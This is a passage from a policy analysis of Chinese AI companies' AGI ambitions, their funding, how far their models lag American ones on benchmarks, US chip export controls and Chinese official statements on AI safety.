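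Liang has acted on these views. He put about 20 billion yuan ($3 billion) of his own money into DeepSeek's first funding round, and he told investors that the company had considered shutting down its consumer products because it put so little effort into them. But he doesn't seem to be in a hurry, or to need to reach AGI first. By his account, DeepSeek's researchers rarely work overtime and can spend about half their time on projects they choose. He also expects the United States to stay ahead for now.

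Tang Jie, Zhipu's founder, sounds more competitive. He has spoken of an "aim to lead the world", and in July 2026 he told staff in a memo that the company would put AGI ahead of short-term sales. The Standard's *Zhipu AI pivots to AGI with "Touch High Plan"* quotes him as writing, "Anything short of the summit is failure." Tang may have had investors in mind, since two months later Zhipu announced plans for the proceeds of a $5 billion fundraising.

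Those plans are better evidence than the memo. According to CNA's *Chinese researchers map out five-stage plan for AI to improve*, Zhipu will put about 60% of the net proceeds, or nearly $3 billion, into its next generation of models and a "fully self-training system".

The founders of Moonshot and MiniMax have said less about how they would get to AGI. Yang Zhilin says he named Moonshot after its mission to reach AGI, and has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years". MiniMax's Yan Junjie compares pursuing AGI to the Long March, the Communist army's gruelling retreat across China in the 1930s. He hopes to reach it with models that handle several kinds of data, such as text and images.

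Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, has an openly commercial reason for wanting AGI. He told investors and the public in early 2025 that wages make up half of the world's GDP, so AGI would create the world's largest industry. But in January 2026, Lin Junyang, the technical lead for Alibaba's Qwen models, told a Beijing conference that meeting delivery requirements took up "the vast majority" of the company's compute, while American laboratories invested heavily in next-generation research (translated in ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026*, 2026). His remarks show how little compute Alibaba could spare for AGI, but they aren't evidence that it lacks interest, because he blamed a shortage of computing power.

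Some executives have been more doubtful. Baidu's chief executive, Robin Li, said that even the most powerful AI was "far from AGI" and that nobody yet knew how to reach that level. Kai-Fu Lee's company 01.AI backed away from building its own foundation models. ChinaTalk reported both in early 2025, before the latest models and most of the new funding, so neither is good evidence of the companies' current views. The investor Allen Zhu Xiaohu had called AGI advocates "delusional", but in February 2025 he said DeepSeek was "almost making me believe in AGI".

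Kyle Chan wrote in his newsletter that many Chinese AI leaders talk openly and frequently about pursuing AGI. For Brookings, he wrote that AGI as a turning point in human history is "less discussed" in China, with Liang and Wu as exceptions. Both can be true if most Chinese founders see AGI as a very powerful product whose arrival would not decide who wins.

### Superintelligence and self-improvement

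Wu has given the clearest statement about superintelligence. In an autumn 2025 speech, he defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities, which is more demanding than his earlier figure of 80% of human capabilities. He said the industry now regarded AGI as a certainty, and that AI would then surpass human intelligence and improve itself. Chan prints the Chinese text, which uses a separate term for superintelligence, so the translation did not exaggerate his claim.

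Other leaders use "superintelligence" for something weaker. At the end of September 2025, Zhipu's chief executive, Zhang Peng, said that the idea was too vague to put a date on. He thought superintelligence might arrive by 2030 but would probably exceed people only in some respects, Business Day (2025) reported. This is a much lower standard, since chess programs already exceed people in one respect. In January 2026, Tang similarly suggested that combining a computer's storage, programming and search might produce "so-called" superintelligence, which might exceed human abilities in certain areas.

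The leading start-ups therefore seem to take AGI seriously, but there is much less evidence that they expect superintelligence in the strong sense. Wu is an exception, and an important one because Alibaba has far more resources than most of the start-ups.

Chinese companies became more interested in AI that improves itself during 2026. In September, researchers from ByteDance, Tsinghua University, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and elsewhere published a five-stage road map for it. In the first stage, an AI carries out improvements that engineers have designed. Later, the AI chooses how to upgrade itself and what it needs to learn. In the last stage, it improves the methods by which AI improves. The paper gives no timetable. CNA also reports that MiniMax's researchers had described a model that ran reinforcement-learning experiments and used the resulting experience in its own learning.

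Neither example shows that a company has committed to full recursive self-improvement. Individual researchers wrote the road map, which is not a ByteDance strategy, and running experiments is only part of AI research. Zhipu has gone further by allocating money to the subject, but "self-training" in Tang's memo means AI systems creating new knowledge by interacting with one another, which could improve a model while people still decided what to build next. Even so, American laboratories are no longer the only places where people are pursuing this aim.

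### Chinese and American spending

The largest Chinese commitments look small next to American ones once they are in dollars a year.

| Who | Plan or funding | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 380 billion yuan over three years for cloud and AI hardware | $17.5 billion a year |
| Bank of China | 1 trillion yuan over five years for the whole AI industry | $28 billion a year |
| DeepSeek | More than 155 billion yuan raised in two rounds in 2026 | About $23 billion in total |
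| Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft | Planned spending in 2026 | $650 billion to $725 billion |

The lower American figure comes from Chan's article for Brookings. The higher one comes from *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026*, a Tom's Hardware article that adds up the companies' capital spending plans after first-quarter earnings. By that count, the four companies will spend an average of about $180 billion each, ten times Alibaba's annual rate. Alibaba's three-year plan is worth about as much as Google's capital spending in 2024 alone. The plan dates from early 2025, so Alibaba may be spending more now, but it would have to raise its spending enormously to close the gap.

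ChinaTalk reports that the Bank of China will provide its trillion yuan through equity, loans, bonds, insurance and leasing, so the money is not a research budget. Companies must repay loans and bonds, and insurance only covers losses. Besides the robots and new materials that the Skeptic pointed out, the money can support chips, data, algorithms and the "low-altitude economy", which includes drones. The bank's chairman named computing centres in eight designated hubs as a priority, which could help a laboratory that needs computing power.

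DeepSeek's finances have changed the most. Liang's rule was "no fundraising, no IPO, no commercialization" (translated by Sinocism, 2026) until June 2026, when he raised about 51 billion yuan. A second round that autumn reportedly raised another 105.5 billion yuan and valued the company at about 615.5 billion yuan ($91.7 billion). Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Adds Multiple Industrial, Financial Investors in New Fundraiser* (2026) calls the second round the largest venture financing ever for a Chinese AI company.

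ChinaTalk's picture of wavering investors is out of date. Early in 2025, Forbes valued DeepSeek at between $1 billion and $10 billion, and no other major Chinese AI start-up was worth more than $3.3 billion. ChinaTalk's Skeptic complained then that Chinese technology giants gave the laboratories "peanuts". Tencent has since put 20 billion yuan (about $3 billion) into DeepSeek over the two rounds, and Moonshot has reached a valuation of $50 billion.

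But the American labs have grown too. OpenAI and Anthropic have each raised more than $100 billion, according to The Straits Times' *DeepSeek raises US$15 billion in challenge to leading US labs*. DeepSeek's $23 billion is less than a quarter of either total. The funding gap is proportionally smaller than in early 2025, but still very large.

DeepSeek, a private company whose stated goal is AGI, has also started to concentrate computing power. The Straits Times' *DeepSeek set to raise at least $15 billion in Tencent-backed funding* reports that the company plans to install at least 160,000 Huawei chips at a data centre in Inner Mongolia. In early 2025, nobody in China was building a cluster of even 100,000 chips. Scattered chips are therefore a weaker reason than before to doubt a race, at least among companies, though the state has not pooled the chips.

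杨 (2026), in *DeepSeek千亿融资细节曝光*, relays a report by The Information that DeepSeek doubled the target for its funding round partly because advanced Nvidia chips kept getting more expensive and partly to protect itself against an AI bubble. If so, DeepSeek is planning for the possibility that AI progress, or at least investors' enthusiasm, will slow. It may still want AGI, but not all its plans depend on reaching it next year.

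Selling shares to the public could pull these companies back toward products. Zhipu and MiniMax have already listed in Hong Kong, and DeepSeek and Moonshot aim to list in early 2027. Some of DeepSeek's investors have pushed it to find more ways to charge users, and it is expanding its teams for AI agents, which could earn money. Liang has protected himself from investor pressure better than most founders. Mint reports that he made investors agree to hold their stakes for five years, and that most of them put their money into a partnership he manages instead of buying shares directly.

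### What the state owns and what it controls

The state's financial role in DeepSeek grew sharply in 2026 but remains small. Bloomberg reported in May that the National Artificial Intelligence Industry Investment Fund would contribute about 10 billion yuan to the company's first funding round. At one point the fund had planned to lead the round. It eventually put in about 1 billion yuan, or 2% of the total. It isn't clear whether the fund lost interest or Liang wanted less state money.

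State investors supplied about 27% of the money in the second round. They included the telecom companies China Mobile and China Telecom, the insurer China Life and the investment bank Citic Securities. The whole round bought 17.3% of DeepSeek, so these investors' share is a little under 5%. They have no votes, according to 郑 (2026), in *DeepSeek第二轮融资落地！31家出资方都是谁？*. The national AI fund is an exception because it invested directly, but its contribution bought only about 0.2% of the company. Liang still owns 67.4%, according to The Standard's *DeepSeek's Liang Wenfeng cements place as world's richest AI model creator*.

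Several of the state investors also had commercial reasons to buy. China's mobile operators run much of the country's computing infrastructure, so DeepSeek could become a valuable customer. Citic Securities is preparing DeepSeek's stock market listing. The investments may also reflect official support, but they came with only a few per cent of the company and no votes. A government that thought AGI was near and would decide the balance of power would probably have wanted more than that.

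Owning shares is only one way for the government to influence a laboratory, and probably not the most important. Officials can delay a chatbot's release until they license it, as they did with Baidu's, and they can restrict imports of American chips, as they did with Nvidia's H200. Both powers are better suited to slowing a company than to making it pursue AGI, although officials could reward a company that does pursue it with quick approval or more chips.

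Founders can argue for AGI when they meet leaders, but the meetings are little evidence of whether they succeed. Liang met Premier Li Qiang at a closed-door symposium on 20 January 2025 and was one of nine speakers, according to Business Recorder. Li also invited Yan to a meeting in early 2026, shortly after MiniMax went public. ChinaTalk's Skeptic cites Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, as a caution. An earlier premier, Li Keqiang, praised Ma in 2013 and invited him to exclusive symposia, but regulators later targeted Alibaba in their crackdown on technology companies.

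The government probably has more influence over Zhipu than over DeepSeek. Zhipu focuses on selling to state customers, and several state-led funds invested in it in March 2025. Government bodies mostly want AI for their own work, which gives Zhipu a reason to make useful products as well as pursue Tang's "summit".

Liang told investors that the government "won't give [them] a cent" if DeepSeek fails. ChinaTalk warns against taking this literally, because the Communist Party could coerce a small lab whenever it wanted. In ChinaTalk's reading, Liang was probably trying to show that he would manage the money carefully. Liang also spoke of a "historic mission" when discussing an end to China's dependence on foreign hardware. His aims overlap with Beijing's more clearly on chips than on AGI.

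### Whether company ambition counts as China racing

Company ambition is good evidence that someone in China wants AGI, but weaker evidence that China is racing to build it. Tang's memo comes closest to expressing a wish to get there first. Liang seems content to let the Americans lead for now and intends to keep publishing his best models.

Yao Shunyu, who left OpenAI and became chief AI scientist at Tencent, said at the Beijing conference in January that Chinese teams can quickly reproduce a method, and sometimes improve on it, once someone has shown that it works. He thought China still had too few people willing to take very risky bets. Training a model on huge amounts of text is a safe bet because others have already done it, but long-term memory and continual learning are not. Yao is describing fast followers, but Liang's project is an exception because continual learning is the kind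 of problem that Yao says Chinese researchers tend to avoid.

Chinese companies do race one another. Tang told the same conference that they were constantly chasing each other and that the leader kept changing. When DeepSeek released a cheap new model in September 2026, shares in MiniMax and Zhipu fell.

State investors' purchases in 2026 made it clearer that the government supports the companies. Beijing may be backing them because it shares their goal or because their models are useful in the meantime.

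The race premise doesn't depend on a national race, however, and Liang could plausibly keep pursuing AGI even if the United States held back. He wanted AGI before most investors took it seriously, has put billions of his own money into it, and controls his company. An American slowdown would give him no obvious reason to stop. He might not be able to continue, though, since he would still need chips, research ideas and Beijing's permission.

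## DeepSeek, chips and the size of the gap

Liang could keep pursuing AGI through an American slowdown only if he had enough computing power. The models from his company, DeepSeek, are the best-known evidence of how far a Chinese laboratory can get with little of it. When DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, many Americans concluded that China had nearly caught up. On most tests since then, the best Chinese models have been three to eight months behind the best American ones, and a shortage of advanced chips seems to be the main reason.

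### V3 and R1

DeepSeek released V3, the model R1 is built on, in December 2024. V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers a model adjusts as it learns, but uses only 37 billion of them for each token (a fragment of text). According to the company's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), it trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens with 2,048 Nvidia H800 chips. The main training run took 2.664 million chip-hours, or just under two months. Training it to handle longer documents took another 119,000 chip-hours, and the final tuning took 5,000. DeepSeek put the cost of all 2.788 million chip-hours at $5.576 million, assuming each chip rents for $2 an hour.

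This figure became famous as the price of building a frontier model, but it covers only the final training run. It leaves out salaries, data, the experiments and failed attempts that led to the design, and the extra training that turned V3 into R1. It is also based on the price of renting chips, although DeepSeek had to buy the chips for its own cluster. Commentators often compared it with the cost of training GPT-4, for which *LLMs4All* (2025), a survey of language models, gives estimates of $50 million to $100 million. But V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4, and training a model of a given quality gets cheaper every year.

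The chip-hours DeepSeek reported for V3 are believable. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) applies standard formulas for how much computing a model of a given size needs, and predicts about 2.5 million chip-hours for V3. The model needed about as much computing as expected for its size, but DeepSeek used its chips very well. According to *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025), Meta used 30.84 million chip-hours, on better chips, for a Llama 3.1 model that performed no better than V3.

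DeepSeek made R1 by giving V3 much more reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and earns rewards for good answers. R1 learned to reason at length before replying. *LLMs4All* rates its reasoning as on par with that of o1, which OpenAI had released in full only five weeks earlier. A small Chinese company seemed to have matched the best American model almost at once, for a few million dollars, on chips that Nvidia had weakened to comply with US rules. DeepSeek then gave the model away, and US stock markets briefly fell.

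R1 did less well against o1 on Epoch AI's capabilities index, scoring 139.3 to o1's 142.7. Epoch AI finds that the best models have gained about 14 points a year since September 2024, so R1 was about three months behind. OpenAI had also already announced a better model, o3, in December 2024. The version it released the following April scored more than seven points above R1, which is over six months of progress. R1 showed that a Chinese company could reproduce a new American method quickly and cheaply, but not that it would have found the method first.

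### V4 and its Chinese rivals

DeepSeek's next major model, V4, came out in April 2026. The larger version has 1.6 trillion parameters, uses 49 billion of them for each token, and was trained on 33 trillion tokens. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per active parameter per token, which gives about 10<sup>25</sup> operations for V4. That is three times as many as for V3 but less than half of Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4, a model from March 2023. The rule leaves out reinforcement learning, which may have added a good deal.

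Much of the work on V4 went into efficiency. According to DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the model handles a million tokens of text with 27% of the computation per token and 10% of the working memory that its predecessor, V3.2, needed. A company short of chips can use savings like these to serve more customers or let its models reason for longer. DeepSeek estimated that V4 was three to six months behind the best models in reasoning.

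Other Chinese companies soon passed it. Zhipu released GLM-5.2 in June and Moonshot released Kimi K3 in July. *중국 AI, 미국 턱밑 추격…문샷AI·딥시크 'AA 평가' 최상위권* (박, 2026) reports that by late October, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro ranked fourth in the world on the general index run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, three points behind the leading American model. DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash, released in September, came sixth on another set of tests, LiveBench, scoring 81.1 against 83.4 for Anthropic's best model. The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's calculation that the gap had shrunk to 3%, from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year. Even so, only three of the top 15 models were Chinese.

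### How far behind?

CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, found a longer lag for V4 than DeepSeek did. It tested the model on nine benchmarks in cybersecurity, software engineering, natural science, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It estimated each model's ability and each question's difficulty, assuming that the chance of a right answer depends on the difference between them. CAISI gave the five fields equal weight and found that V4 had about the same ability as GPT-5, an American model that was eight months older. OpenAI's newest model at the time, GPT-5.5, had about 12 times V4's odds of solving a given task.

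The British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) looked only at cybersecurity. Its July 2026 paper, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, put GLM-5.2 and V4 four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released from January to September 2025. On 70 short tasks, GLM-5.2 matched an American model four months older, and V4 matched one five months older. AISI also had the models attack a simulated company network, a 32-step task that would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far as a model nearly seven months older. V4 did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and wasn't the best American model even when it was released, so V4's lag on this task was more than seven months, the top of the paper's range.

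| Who measured | When | What they compared | Chinese lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Data from 2023 to December 2025 | Best American and Chinese models on a general index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| DeepSeek | April 2026 | V4 on reasoning benchmarks | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | May 2026 | V4 on nine benchmarks in five fields | About 8 months |
| AISI | July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and V4 on cyber tasks only | 4 to 7 months |
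| Bloomberg Intelligence, in The Business Times | October 2026 | Best scores on LiveBench | 3% of the score |

Part of the disagreement is about which tests to use. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose to publish, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI chose its tests before seeing any results, and two of them were not public. On one of these, in which a model rewrites programs in another language, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 78%. Companies can train for well-known benchmarks, deliberately or not, so non-public tests are better evidence of general ability.

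A model can also score almost as well as another while being months behind it. V4 came within three points of GPT-5.5 on all three of CAISI's mathematics tests because both models got nearly everything right. An average that includes many such tests will show near parity. Caixin Global (2026), for example, reports that Stanford's annual AI Index found a gap of 2.7% between the best American and Chinese models in April, when CAISI was measuring a lag of eight months.

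Turning scores into months also takes judgement, because companies release models at irregular intervals and two models rarely have the same score. scaling01 points out that one can compare the trailing model with the next American model above it, the next one below it, or a smooth line through all the American models. R1 scored between o1-mini, from September 2024, and o1, from that December, so it was four months behind if compared with o1-mini, one month behind if compared with o1, and about three months behind using the smooth line.

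The gap in months can also be a poor guide to the gap in ability. AISI matched the Chinese models with American ones released between September 2025 and February 2026. In April 2026, two new American models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made some of the largest jumps in cyber ability that AISI had seen, and it warned that its estimate did not predict how soon open models would match them. A joint test in July suggests that Kimi K3 had not yet matched them. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps of the simulated attack, while the best American models completed 28.5. Each model also tried to exploit 41 flaws in the Chrome browser. The best American models took full control in about 20 cases, and Kimi K3 did so in none.

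It is harder to say whether the gap is growing. CAISI's chart shows the United States pulling away. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* compares this with Artificial Analysis's index, where the gap had stayed about the same, and suggests that CAISI probably has a political agenda. President Trump's AI plan does direct CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, according to NIST, CAISI's parent agency. But CAISI published its method and reproduced one of DeepSeek's own scores to check that it was running V4 properly. In *DeepSeek V4 Signals a New Phase in the U.S.-China AI Rivalry*, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations also says the gap may be widening, because American companies use AI to speed up their research.

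The October results suggest the opposite, but they come from the kind of public benchmark on which V4 had also looked closer than it was. The best estimate of the lag in general ability is seven or eight months as of spring 2026, though it may have shrunk since then. The size of the lag matters for pacing because Amodei's limit would allow about half as much delay with a four-month lead as with an eight-month lead.

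### Distillation

Since the release of R1, American companies have accused Chinese laboratories of distillation, or training on the outputs of American models. In April 2026 the White House science office also accused foreign entities, mainly Chinese ones, of large-scale efforts to extract knowledge from American models. The Business Times reports that Chinese models could face bans in the United States as a result.

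The accusations are plausible, but outsiders can't easily check them. The best evidence would be the American companies' records of who sent which questions to their models. Chinese technical reports don't settle the matter. The "on-policy distillation" that DeepSeek describes using to train V4 was from its own models rather than American ones. The company trained separate specialists in subjects such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate them all.

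Uneven results are weak evidence that a company has copied other companies' models. The Decoder suggests that distillation may explain why Kimi K3 is much worse than American models at exploiting software flaws. Distillation trains a model on another model's answers, and the American companies' public models have safeguards against requests for cyberattacks. If Moonshot had relied heavily on their answers, Kimi K3 would probably have this weakness. But Moonshot could also have put less effort into teaching the model these skills, or lacked the chips for the long practice runs they require.

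Distillation can't explain everything that Chinese laboratories have achieved. A lab can't learn how to train a model on 2,048 chips, or how to cut its working memory by 90%, by copying another model's answers. DeepSeek worked out much of this itself, though it also built on published research from both countries. Chinese companies publish enough of their methods for others to test them, so their engineering is easier to verify than the accusations against them.

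Even if the accusations are true, China could still build advanced AI without access to American models, since ChinaTalk's estimate of a 13- or 14-month lag already assumes no help from American advances. But a laboratory that relied on copying would have trouble reaching AGI first, because it could only distil capabilities that existing models already have.

### Talent, electricity and data

Qian thinks that China's supposed advantages in engineers, electricity and data would matter little during an American slowdown.

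She cites research that followed 100 researchers of Chinese origin who worked at American institutions in 2019. In 2025, 87 of them were still there. Researchers of Chinese origin make up 35.7% of the top AI researchers in the United States. Chinese laboratories struggle to lure them back because the laboratories pay about one eighth as much and have fewer chips to test new ideas. At the end of 2025, DeepSeek had about one twentieth as many staff as Anthropic.

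These figures show no general exodus from the United States. They are less informative about people who never left China, and DeepSeek is evidence that a Chinese company can train good researchers at home. Its small staff is probably not a sign of weakness, given how close its models have come to the leading American ones with so few people.

China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States. Qian replies that China has less per person and that industry uses almost two thirds of it. The second point is stronger, but a government that wanted AGI badly enough could divert power from factories. Her best argument is that electricity is useless for AI without chips and memory, and that China has far too little of both. Cheap power does let Chinese companies run less efficient chips. If China learned to make enough of its own chips, its electricity could become a real advantage,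 though Qian does not expect this during a slowdown.

China's supposed advantage in data is weaker still. Only about 1.1% of web content is in Chinese, and apps such as WeChat close their content to outsiders, so Chinese and American laboratories mostly train on the same Western internet. Raw text also matters less than it did. Qian cites an estimate by the research firm SemiAnalysis that initial training on text took 67% of OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined computing power in early 2024 and will take 7% by late 2026, while the share for later training, including reinforcement learning, rises from about 5% to 55%. Later training needs specialised problems and data, which Chinese laboratories often buy. It also uses many chips, so the shift probably makes the chip shortage a bigger handicap.

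### Export controls from 2022 to 2026

Liang has long said that chips are his main constraint. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* cites a 2024 interview in which he said that money had "never been the problem" and that the problem was "bans on shipments of advanced chips". He has since raised outside money, reportedly in part because Nvidia's chips kept getting more expensive.

The bans began in October 2022, when the US government stopped companies from selling the most advanced AI chips, and the equipment for making them, to China without a licence. The rules covered chips that combined high computing speed with fast connections to other chips. Nvidia responded with the H800, which had slower connections but kept most of the computing speed. In October 2023, the government tightened the rules to cover the H800. DeepSeek trained V3 on H800s, so V3 is better evidence about the loophole in the 2022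 rules than about the later controls.

Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the new rules. In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for it too, and Nvidia took a $5.5 billion charge, according to RTTNews' *Nvidia Resumes H200 Chip Production For China After Receiving Purchase Orders* (2026). The administration allowed H20 sales again that summer.

In December 2025, Trump went further and said Nvidia could sell the H200, a considerably more powerful chip, to approved Chinese customers. According to Tom's Hardware's *The Nvidia H200 export saga, as it happened*, Chinese companies had put more effort into their own chips since the bans began, and officials hoped that selling them a good but older American chip would slow this down. Under a January 2026 rule, Nvidia could export to China at most half as many of these chips as it shipped to American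 customers. Each chip also had to pass through the United States for testing, and the government would collect a 25% duty there.

Beijing was less eager, and considered letting companies import H200s only if they also bought Chinese chips. Officials asked Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent how many H200s they wanted, and in January China reportedly agreed to let in several hundred thousand. But in late February, Nvidia still had no revenue from the exports and did not know whether China would allow any (The Straits Times' *Nvidia gets US licence for small amount of H200 chip exports*). Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, later said that both governments had approved them and that production was restarting.

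By May, the United States had cleared ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips, with a limit of 75,000, but none had received any. Engadget's *US reportedly allows 10 Chinese companies to buy NVIDIA's coveted H200* reports that the buyers had pulled back after guidance from the Chinese government, which wanted them to use domestic chips. The government also worried that the H200s might contain hidden vulnerabilities, since they had to pass through American territory.

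Nvidia sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips from the H200's generation to Chinese customers in the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, according to Financial Express' *Has Nvidia stopped US-approved H200 shipments to China* (2026). Several large internet companies eventually got about 10,000 H200s each, but around 600,000 more were in Hong Kong, pending Beijing's permission to enter the mainland.

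Nvidia announced on 17 November that it had stopped shipping licensed H200 chips to China, but did not say why. The day before, the US government had restricted chip sales to foreign data centres that planned to give Chinese companies remote access (The Straits Times' *Nvidia stops selling AI chips to China despite US approval*). China's commerce ministry promised countermeasures. According to The Vanguard USA's *Nvidia Stops Shipping Licensed H200 Chips to China* (2026), the CSET researcher Jacob Feldgoise said that China had largely refused deliveries even before Nvidia stopped.

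### How much computing power Chinese companies have

Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of the shortage. Huang has said that the Chinese market for AI chips could reach about $50 billion a year. Even if Nvidia had kept selling $2.4 billion of chips there every quarter, it would have met only about a fifth of that demand.

Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers supply some of the rest. Huawei's Ascend 910C is still slower than Nvidia's best chips, but Tom's Hardware reports that it is becoming good enough for many commercial and government uses as factories produce fewer defective ones. DeepSeek plans a cluster of at least 160,000 Huawei chips, which suggests that it expects Huawei to deliver in large numbers. The cluster would have less computing power than one with the same number of Nvidia's latest chips.

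Chinese companies can also rent American chips in other countries or buy smuggled ones. Smuggled chips are hard to count, but the rental market seems to be large. The investment bank Jefferies forecast that the November rules could cut Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year. The rules also affect other buyers, so not all of that revenue reflects Chinese demand, and Nvidia expects to sell the chips elsewhere. Still, the forecast cut is several times what Nvidia earned from direct sales to China.

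The size of individual training runs shows the effect of the shortage more directly. These are Epoch AI's estimates for some models released in 2025, along with their scores on its general index. Epoch labels the figures for Qwen3-Max and GPT-5 speculative.

| Model | Developer | Training computation (operations) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 4.0 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 139.3 |
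| Kimi K2 Thinking | Moonshot | 4.2 × 10<sup>24</sup> | 145.1 |
| Qwen3-Max | Alibaba | 1.5 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 145.3 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | 6.6 × 10<sup>25</sup> | 150.0 |
| Grok 3 | xAI | 3.5 × 10<sup>26</sup> | 138.7 |

xAI used about 80 times as much computation for Grok 3 as Moonshot used for Kimi K2 Thinking, and got a worse model. Moonshot had nine more months in which to learn from others, but the comparison still shows that a shortage of chips doesn't translate directly into a worse model. It probably costs Chinese companies more in experiments. A laboratory with few spare chips can reproduce a method that others have proved, but it can't afford to try many unproven ones. This fits Yao Shunyu's description of Chinese teams as quick to copy and slow to take risks.

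Chinese models are also much cheaper to use. AISI paid an average of $0.28 for V4 to solve a cyber task that cost $12.50 with Claude Opus 4.5. Some of that difference comes from efficient design, but Chinese companies are also in a price war and may be making little or no profit.

### Missing will or missing chips?

In early 2025, ChinaTalk's Believer blamed China's lack of very large clusters on a chip shortage, and its Skeptic on a lack of belief in AGI. The Skeptic's best evidence was that China had added a million or more chips in 2024, enough in theory for ten clusters of 100,000 chips each, but they were scattered and often idle.

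The Skeptic's arithmetic understates how hard it was to pool the chips. To train one large model, a company needs chips that work well together, with fast connections between them. The million chips were of different types, including some that Nvidia had weakened for the Chinese market, and they belonged to many owners. Moving them into one building would not have produced an American-style cluster.

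The idle chips are harder for the Believer to explain, since a country desperate for computing power would probably not waste it. But local officials had built many of the centres without customers in mind, so the waste may show poor planning more than a lack of interest in AGI among the laboratories. The waste still counts against the idea that the central government saw AGI as urgent in 2024, because an urgent national programme would have taken over the idle centres or at least stopped cities from building more.

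Chinese companies' response when chips became available in 2026 is better evidence. The large internet companies ordered H200s, companies rented American chips abroad, and DeepSeek planned its Huawei cluster. This demand doesn't prove that they are racing toward AGI, because they also want chips for chatbots and shopping apps. But the absence of very large clusters is no longer good evidence that they lack the will to build them. The American licences would not have allowed such a cluster anyway, since their limit of 75,000 chips was below the 100,000 that ChinaTalk used as its yardstick.

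The Chinese government, by contrast, chose not to let in the 600,000 H200s in Hong Kong. They would have been enough for six clusters of 100,000 chips, and are almost 300 times as many as DeepSeek used to train V3.

Chinese officials can still argue that relying on American chips is dangerous in a long contest, and the end of Nvidia's shipments in November showed how quickly the supply could disappear. But chips already delivered keep working after sales stop, so this danger is also a reason to stockpile American chips while they are available.

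Beijing had even considered requiring companies that imported H200s to buy Chinese chips too, which would have let it stockpile American chips while supporting its own chipmakers. A government in a hurry to build AGI would probably have taken that option. Fear of hidden vulnerabilities might explain some of Beijing's caution, but it let several companies have 10,000 H200s each, so it evidently did not consider them too dangerous to use.

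Chinese companies are held back mainly by a shortage of chips, and the Chinese government has not acted urgently enough to get them chips as fast as it could. This supports the view that Beijing is not racing to build AGI first. It gives less assurance that Beijing will stay out of a race, because the government could change its mind much faster than Huawei could build new factories. As long as the H200s remain in Hong Kong, Beijing could greatly increase its companies' computing power by letting those chips through customs.

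## What Chinese officials and scientists say about the dangers

Beijing's decision on whether to let in the H200s in Hong Kong to speed up its companies depends partly on how dangerous Chinese leaders think advanced AI is. Since 2023 they have often said that AI must stay under human control, and in November 2026 the Party journal *Qiushi* printed a warning that AI might threaten human survival. But the Chinese rules that have delayed companies and cost them money mostly guard against political dangers such as forbidden speech. They do much less about loss of control, in which AI systems act against human intentions and people cannot stop or correct them.

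### Human control in official texts

Xi Jinping announced the Global AI Governance Initiative on 18 October 2023 at a forum on the Belt and Road, China's overseas infrastructure programme (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson's Remarks on the Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023). The official English text puts equal emphasis on development and security (Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Global AI Governance Initiative*, 2023).

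Beijing asks the organisations that develop AI to "ensure that AI always remains under human control" and to build systems that others can review, monitor and trace. The Ministry of Foreign Affairs text also proposes testing AI according to its level of risk. IAPP's *China launches Global AI Governance Initiative* (2023) quotes Beijing as saying that all countries should have "equal rights" to develop AI, whatever their "size, strength or social system".

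The passages on technology blocs are clearly aimed at the United States. Beijing opposes "drawing ideological lines or forming exclusive groups" to stop other countries from developing AI, and objects to disrupting the supply chain through "unilateral coercive measures". Chinese officials regularly use the latter phrase for American sanctions and export controls, and Washington tightened its chip controls the same month.

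None of this commits China to much. The text uses the verbs "should" and "call for", and it doesn't define human control, name a capability at which a developer would have to stop, or give anyone the right to inspect a laboratory. Beijing also wants developers to share AI under open-source terms, which conflicts with the aim of human control because nobody can recall a model's weights once a company has published them, even if the model proves dangerous.

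China's UN ambassador, Zhang Jun, spoke about human control and equal access at the Security Council's AI briefing in July 2023 (ETO AGORA, *2023 Remarks by Ambassador Zhang at the UNSC Briefing on AI*, 2023). That October, he asked the UN to circulate the *Global AI Governance Initiative* to the General Assembly (Zhang, 2023). This brought the initiative to developing countries' attention but gave it no legal force.

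In July 2025 China published a 13-point Global AI Governance Action Plan at the World AI Conference in Shanghai. On safety, it proposes risk assessments, stricter management of riskier systems and shared warnings about threats. Much of the rest covers computing infrastructure, data, energy use and help for developing countries. Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization at the same conference. Qing Yuan (2026), writing in *Qiushi*, says the organisation was established in Shanghai in 2026 and describes it as China's response to calls from the Global South. Spreading AI to poorer countries therefore seems at least as important to the organisation as keeping AI under control.

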